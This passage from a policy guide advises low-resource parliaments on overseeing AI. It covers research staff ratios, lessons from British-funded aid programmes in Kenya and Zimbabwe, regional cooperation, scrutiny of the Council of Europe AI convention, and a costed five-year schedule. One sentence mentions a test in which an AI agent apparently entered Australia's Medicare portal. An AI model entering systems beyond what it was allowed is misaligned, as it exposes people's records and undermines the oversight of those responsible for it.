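These income figures date from the winter of 2023–24, before most parliaments used AI, but by 2026 most did. IPU's *Implementing AI in parliaments* (2026) reports that officials from 23 parliaments heard at a May meeting in Rome that the least digitally mature parliaments had almost no rules or structures for governing AI. IPU scheduled a presentation of the 2026 edition's key findings for 2 December, so a clerk can now check whether the gap has changed.

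Research staff matter more than websites for AI oversight. The figures below for Kenya and Zimbabwe come from Vogel and Punton's descriptions of the two parliaments between 2014 and 2017, and those for Britain come from Draman and colleagues.

| Parliament | Members | Research staff | Members per researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya, both houses | 418 | About 33 | About 13 |
| Zimbabwe, both houses | 350 | Fewer than 20 | More than 17 |
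| Hypothetical parliament | 150 | 4 | About 38 |
| UK House of Commons, 1990s | About 650 | About 200, including librarians | About 3 |

AI systems can now do some of a researcher's work cheaply, such as comparing two bills or summarising a long report in another language. This should help a parliament with four researchers more than one with two hundred. But an AI system can't read a contract that the ministry hasn't released, and a committee shouldn't use a supplier's model to judge that supplier. Two other problems came up at the Rome meeting. A tool with access to unpublished committee papers could reveal their contents in text it writes for someone else, and one parliament had to find and test a replacement at short notice after a provider switched off its model. A low-resource parliament should therefore give such tools only published documents, have the researcher check every quotation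 against the original, and keep a second tool in reserve.

### What aid programmes left behind

BCURE, the British aid programme that helped pay for Uganda's Research Week, also supported the parliaments of Zimbabwe and Kenya. VakaYiko, a consortium led by the British charity INASP, did the work in Zimbabwe, and a team led by the African Institute for Development Policy (AFIDEP) did it in Kenya. Vogel and Punton compared the two.

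| | Kenya | Zimbabwe |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 11 researchers, a five-day residential course, then mentoring | 20 staff, including the whole research department |
| Time abroad | Two researchers spent a month at POST in London | Staff visited the parliaments of Ghana and Uganda |
| Cost of each person's trip | £6,500 | £6,000 |
| In use at the end | Peer review and a template for briefs | None of the new tools |
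| Adopted but not in use | Guidelines on evidence, approved for all members and clerks | None |
| More money for research | No evidence | No evidence |
| Better scrutiny of government | No evidence | No evidence |

The trips cost almost the same but had very different results. The two Kenyans came home with a month's experience and a mentor, and their managers let them change how the unit worked. Colleagues who had not attended the course also began to write better briefs. In Zimbabwe, several trainees felt that the course taught them nothing new, and larger donor programmes were already training the same people. But Kenya's research unit was expanding and its managers wanted the help, so the month in London does not fully explain the better results there.

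The last two rows are discouraging. The Kenyan unit produced better briefs but did not get its own budget, and Vogel and Punton doubted that members had much incentive to use the briefs to challenge the government. A parliament that trains researchers without changing how members use the research may get good documents that nobody uses. The plan therefore ties each briefing to a hearing.

Less is known about what lasted for years, because the evaluation ended soon after the funding. The best sign in Kenya is that parliament itself paid for later in-house workshops, to which AFIDEP contributed. The parliaments of Ghana, Uganda and Zimbabwe later shared knowledge through a follow-on project, described in ACEPA's *Building Capacity of Parliaments for Evidence Informed Policy Making*. This shows continued interest, but also that part of the work still depended on an outside project.

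VakaYiko trained 1,164 people in 11 countries, according to INASP's *Lessons from the three years of the VakaYiko EIPM programme*, but that count is weak evidence of lasting change. Clara Richards, who directed the programme, wrote in the foreword to INASP's *Approaches to developing capacity for the use of evidence in policy making* (2016) that people who want to change an institution need leadership and the ability to persuade as much as technical skill. The hypothetical parliament should look for all three in its AI researcher, since the job includes getting a reluctant ministry to hand over a contract.

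There is less evidence from Asian parliaments. BCURE's projects in Bangladesh and Pakistan worked with ministries and civil service academies, which added the courses to their own programmes. Vogel and Punton warned that courses adopted this way tend to get shorter and lose the follow-up support that made them work.

### Sharing the work with other parliaments

In the 2024 survey, 70% of parliaments were willing to support others but only 46% did. A small parliament can draw on that goodwill by asking for something specific. "Could one of your researchers comment on an eight-page draft by the 20th?" is easier to agree to than a general request for cooperation.

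Neighbouring parliaments can also share the work of writing briefings. If five parliaments each want briefings on the same five services, and each briefing takes ten working days to write, a parliament working alone would spend 50 days. If each parliament writes one briefing and spends two days adapting each of the other four, it spends 18 days. The saving depends on the services being similar, which is likely where the same foreign suppliers sell to every government in the region. Each parliament still has to check its own contract.

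The channels for this already exist. IPU's *Innovation Tracker Issue 26* (2026) reports that staff from nine parliaments joined a webinar of its Southern Africa hub in May 2026 on how Mauritius uses AI to transcribe debates. The hub could hold a similar session on questioning AI suppliers. The Pacific hub has proposed a shared register of suppliers, so that a parliament doesn't lose what it knows when an employee leaves. If the register also included each supplier's answers about testing and incidents, members could see whether a company tells two governments different things.

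The Pacific staff also found that many procurement rules define a "local" supplier as one registered in the country, which leaves small states with almost nobody to hire for specialist digital work. Such a rule could also stop a committee from paying an expert at a university in a neighbouring country, so the clerk should check the parliament's procurement rules before year two.

The IPU, the Commonwealth Parliamentary Association and UNDP offer free events, so a committee needs only the time to attend. The speakers announced for the IPU's webinar on extreme risks included a former member of Costa Rica's Legislative Assembly, whose experience is closer to a small country's than that of speakers from Washington or Brussels.

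A joint letter to a company needs a few rules so that the slowest parliament doesn't hold it up. One clerk writes the text, using the five questions for companies. The letter goes out on a fixed date, signed by whichever chairs have agreed by then. All the parliaments set the same deadline and publish the company's answers on the same day. Each country attaches a page about the systems used there, because the company could otherwise answer all five parliaments in general terms.

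Regional assemblies can go further and draft a model law for national parliaments to adapt. The Parliamentary Forum of the Southern African Development Community has done this on several subjects, including child marriage in 2016. Parliaments are not obliged to adopt a model law, but it can be ready much sooner than a treaty can take effect. The African Union adopted its convention on cybersecurity and personal data in 2014, but it came into force only in 2023, after the fifteenth country ratified it. For AI, a shared definition of an incident and a shared reporting form would be most useful. A company could then fill in one form for five countries, and the countries' cybersecurity teams could compare the reports. Declarations are easier to agree on but have less effect. *AI policy resources* lists a 2025 declaration on AI governance by the BRICS Parliamentary Forum, which brings together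 parliaments of large emerging economies.

### Approving a treaty on AI

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI opened for signature in September 2024. Countries outside Europe can join, but those that took no part in the negotiations need an invitation. A researcher can prepare members in a week for the debate on joining, and members can cover most of the important issues with four questions to the foreign minister.

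1. Will the duties apply to private companies? The convention binds public authorities and companies acting for them. For other companies, each state can apply the same duties or choose "other appropriate measures", which could be weak.
2. Which body will supervise compliance, and how many of its posts have someone in them?
3. Who will write the report that each state owes within two years of joining, and will parliament see it first?
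4. How will the government deal with what the convention leaves out? It does not cover national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect national security. It also exempts research on systems not yet in use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

The last exemption would probably not protect a test like the one in which OpenAI's agent entered Australia's Medicare portal, but a company could argue otherwise.

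States that join the convention can't opt out of individual articles, apart from a limited exception for federal countries, so members of parliament can't remove a weak provision. They can attach conditions to their own approval, such as a yearly report from the minister. The convention concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and barely addresses engineered pathogens or loss of control. Its most useful article for AI safety requires each state to consider whether some uses of AI need a ban or a moratorium, and a committee can ask to see that assessment.

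### Donors' priorities and copied laws

Critics of aid to parliaments object that donors choose the subject. Draman and colleagues found little demand for evidence on budgets in many African legislatures, partly because the executive dominates budget decisions and partly because major donors still dictate how governments spend money. Vogel and Punton add that where a government can barely pay salaries, officials will welcome almost any project that brings funds. An institution may then adopt a reform only on the surface to get the money. A donor government may also have its own AI companies to promote.

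Donors may influence parliament's priorities, but refusing their help would leave many parliaments with only the government's information. The committee can reduce this risk by finishing its stocktake before it meets any donor, so that it asks for help with a gap it has already chosen. Parliament should pay the researcher's salary itself and let donors fund only things that can stop without harm, such as a visit or a translation. Outside priorities are sometimes useful, though. Constituents are unlikely to write in about engineered pandemics, so a donor's briefing on them may fill a gap that members would have missed.

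The objection to copying foreign laws is that a small state can't enforce them. A foreign act may be written for a regulator with hundreds of staff. In the hypothetical country, the data protection authority already has three fewer people than its current duties require. An unenforced duty can do harm, because the government can point to the law and stop looking for another solution.

Some borrowed clauses need little enforcement. Prosecutors can use a copied offence on faked recordings in the existing courts, and a shared definition of an incident takes no extra resources to apply. Large companies may also follow a rule in a small market if they already follow it elsewhere, because a separate procedure would be more trouble. The drafter should note beside each borrowed clause which office will apply it and how many hours a year that will take. If the office can't spare those hours, members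 should fund them or delete the clause.

### The schedule

The table covers all five years. Months count from the start of the term, and the weeks are those of the researcher.

| Measure | When | Weeks over five years | What has to come first | What it fails without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Short term** | | | | |
| AI on the committee's agenda | Month 1, then half a day a week | 22 | Nothing | The reserved half-day |
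| Stocktake | Months 1–2, with updates in years 3 and 5 | 6 | Nothing | An owner and a date for each gap |
| Training | Month 4, with a refresher in year 3 | 3 | Stocktake | A real hearing within a month |
| Letter, written question, hearing | Months 4–5, then yearly | 4 | Stocktake | Power to make a minister attend |
| Technical briefing | Months 6–7, then yearly until year 4 | 8 | Hearing | Sight of the contract |
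| Budget check | Month 11, then yearly | 5 | Stocktake | Figures before the vote |
| **Medium term** | | | | |
| First bill | Decision in month 7, passage by month 19 | 2 | Stocktake | Government support |
| Work with neighbouring parliaments | Years 2–4 | 3 | One briefing to offer | Two willing neighbours |
| Start of incident reporting | Month 25 | None, the clerk tests the line | Bill and on-call rota | Somebody awake at night |
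| Treaty scrutiny | Year 3 | 1 | A treaty before parliament | A minister who answers |
| Hearing on the act's review | Month 56 | 1 | Passage by month 21 | The auditors' access to reports |

The 55 weeks equal a quarter of one researcher's working time over five years, at 44 working weeks a year. The clerk adds about three weeks a year, and the drafter six weeks and two days in the first year. The budget prices this time at roughly $400 per person per week, calculated from the Ugandan research department's 2017 figures. New spending covers printing and translation ($1,000 a year), witness travel ($1,000) and backup internet ($600), plus $2,500 in year two for a visit to a neighbouring parliament.

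| Year | Main work | Researcher weeks | All staff weeks | Staff cost | New spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stocktake, training, first hearing, draft bill | 15.2 | 24.6 | $9,840 | $2,600 |
| 2 | Passing the bill, joint letter | 10.2 | 13.2 | $5,280 | $5,100 |
| 3 | Incident reporting starts, treaty | 12.2 | 15.2 | $6,080 | $2,600 |
| 4 | Briefings, checks on the new duty | 9.2 | 12.2 | $4,880 | $2,600 |
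| 5 | Review of the act, handover | 8.2 | 11.2 | $4,480 | $2,600 |
| Total | | 55 | 76.4 | $30,560 | $15,500 |

Two thirds of the $46,060 goes to salaries that the state already pays. Prices in other countries may be several times higher, but the work should take a similar number of weeks.

The first year has the most work, and the order of the steps matters. In month 4 the chair books a hearing with the welfare minister and sends the letter to the supplier of the benefits software. The researcher trains the committee later that month. The hearing takes place in the middle of month 5, while members still remember the training. It is their best chance to make the minister hand over the contract and the test results, which the researcher needs for the technical briefing in months 6 and 7.

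The bill can't wait until the end of the year, as the committee first intended. If parliament stops sitting for the campaign at the end of month 58, the bill has to pass by month 21 to leave 37 months for an audit review three years after passage and a hearing after that. The committee therefore decides in month 7, the drafter works in months 8 and 9, and the house has until month 19, which leaves two months to spare. If the bill passes after month 21, members should shorten the review period to two years.

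Incident reporting depends on money from outside parliament's own budget. An allowance of $15 a night for the person on call would cost the government about $5,500 a year. Members have to get it into the budget they vote on in month 12, so that the on-call rota is running when the clerk tests the emergency line in month 23.

Vogel and Punton found that exchanges have little effect on their own, so the visit in year two has to produce something. The researcher spends a week with colleagues in a neighbouring parliament and returns with a joint letter and a common incident form. In years three and four, the researcher adapts the neighbours' briefings.

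### If the money halves

Members should give priority to work they can't make up later. They can postpone a briefing for a year, but a bill that misses its month 21 deadline won't be reviewed before the election, and a supplier that gets no letter for two years will conclude that nobody is monitoring it.

The following cuts save 27 of the 55 weeks:

- The researcher prepares only for the six meetings a year at which the committee discusses AI, at a day and a half each (saves 13 weeks).
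- The researcher writes one technical briefing, on the benefits software, and none of the other three (6 weeks).
- The committee checks the budget in years one and three only (3 weeks).
- The clerk, not the researcher, writes a two-page handover note, and nobody updates the stocktake in year three (2 weeks).
- The committee drops the refresher, the treaty study and the joint letter (3 weeks).

The committee can cut new spending to $8,000 and still keep the backup internet if it also cancels the visit and halves its budgets for printing and witnesses' travel.

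These cuts leave the committee only nine days a year for its regular work. Nobody will follow up every promise, so the committee should make at most two recommendations a year. It will also depend more on briefings from its neighbours, who may stop sending them if they get only one in return.

### Before the election

Many parliaments drop unfinished bills at an election, and a committee's resolution usually lapses with the committee. The plan's last year therefore has fixed dates. The audit office's review is due in month 55, and the committee questions the minister on it early in month 56. The committee sends its last recommendations by the end of that month so that replies, due within 60 days, arrive before parliament stops sitting.

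By month 58 the clerk puts together a file with the updated stocktake, every unanswered question, supplier contacts and contract expiry dates. The clerk also books the next training course for the first three months of the new term. The outgoing house should write the regular AI item into its standing orders, since those normally survive an election and the resolution that created the item may not. If the house won't agree, the clerk can put the item on the draft agenda for the new committee's first meeting and let members decide whether to keep it.
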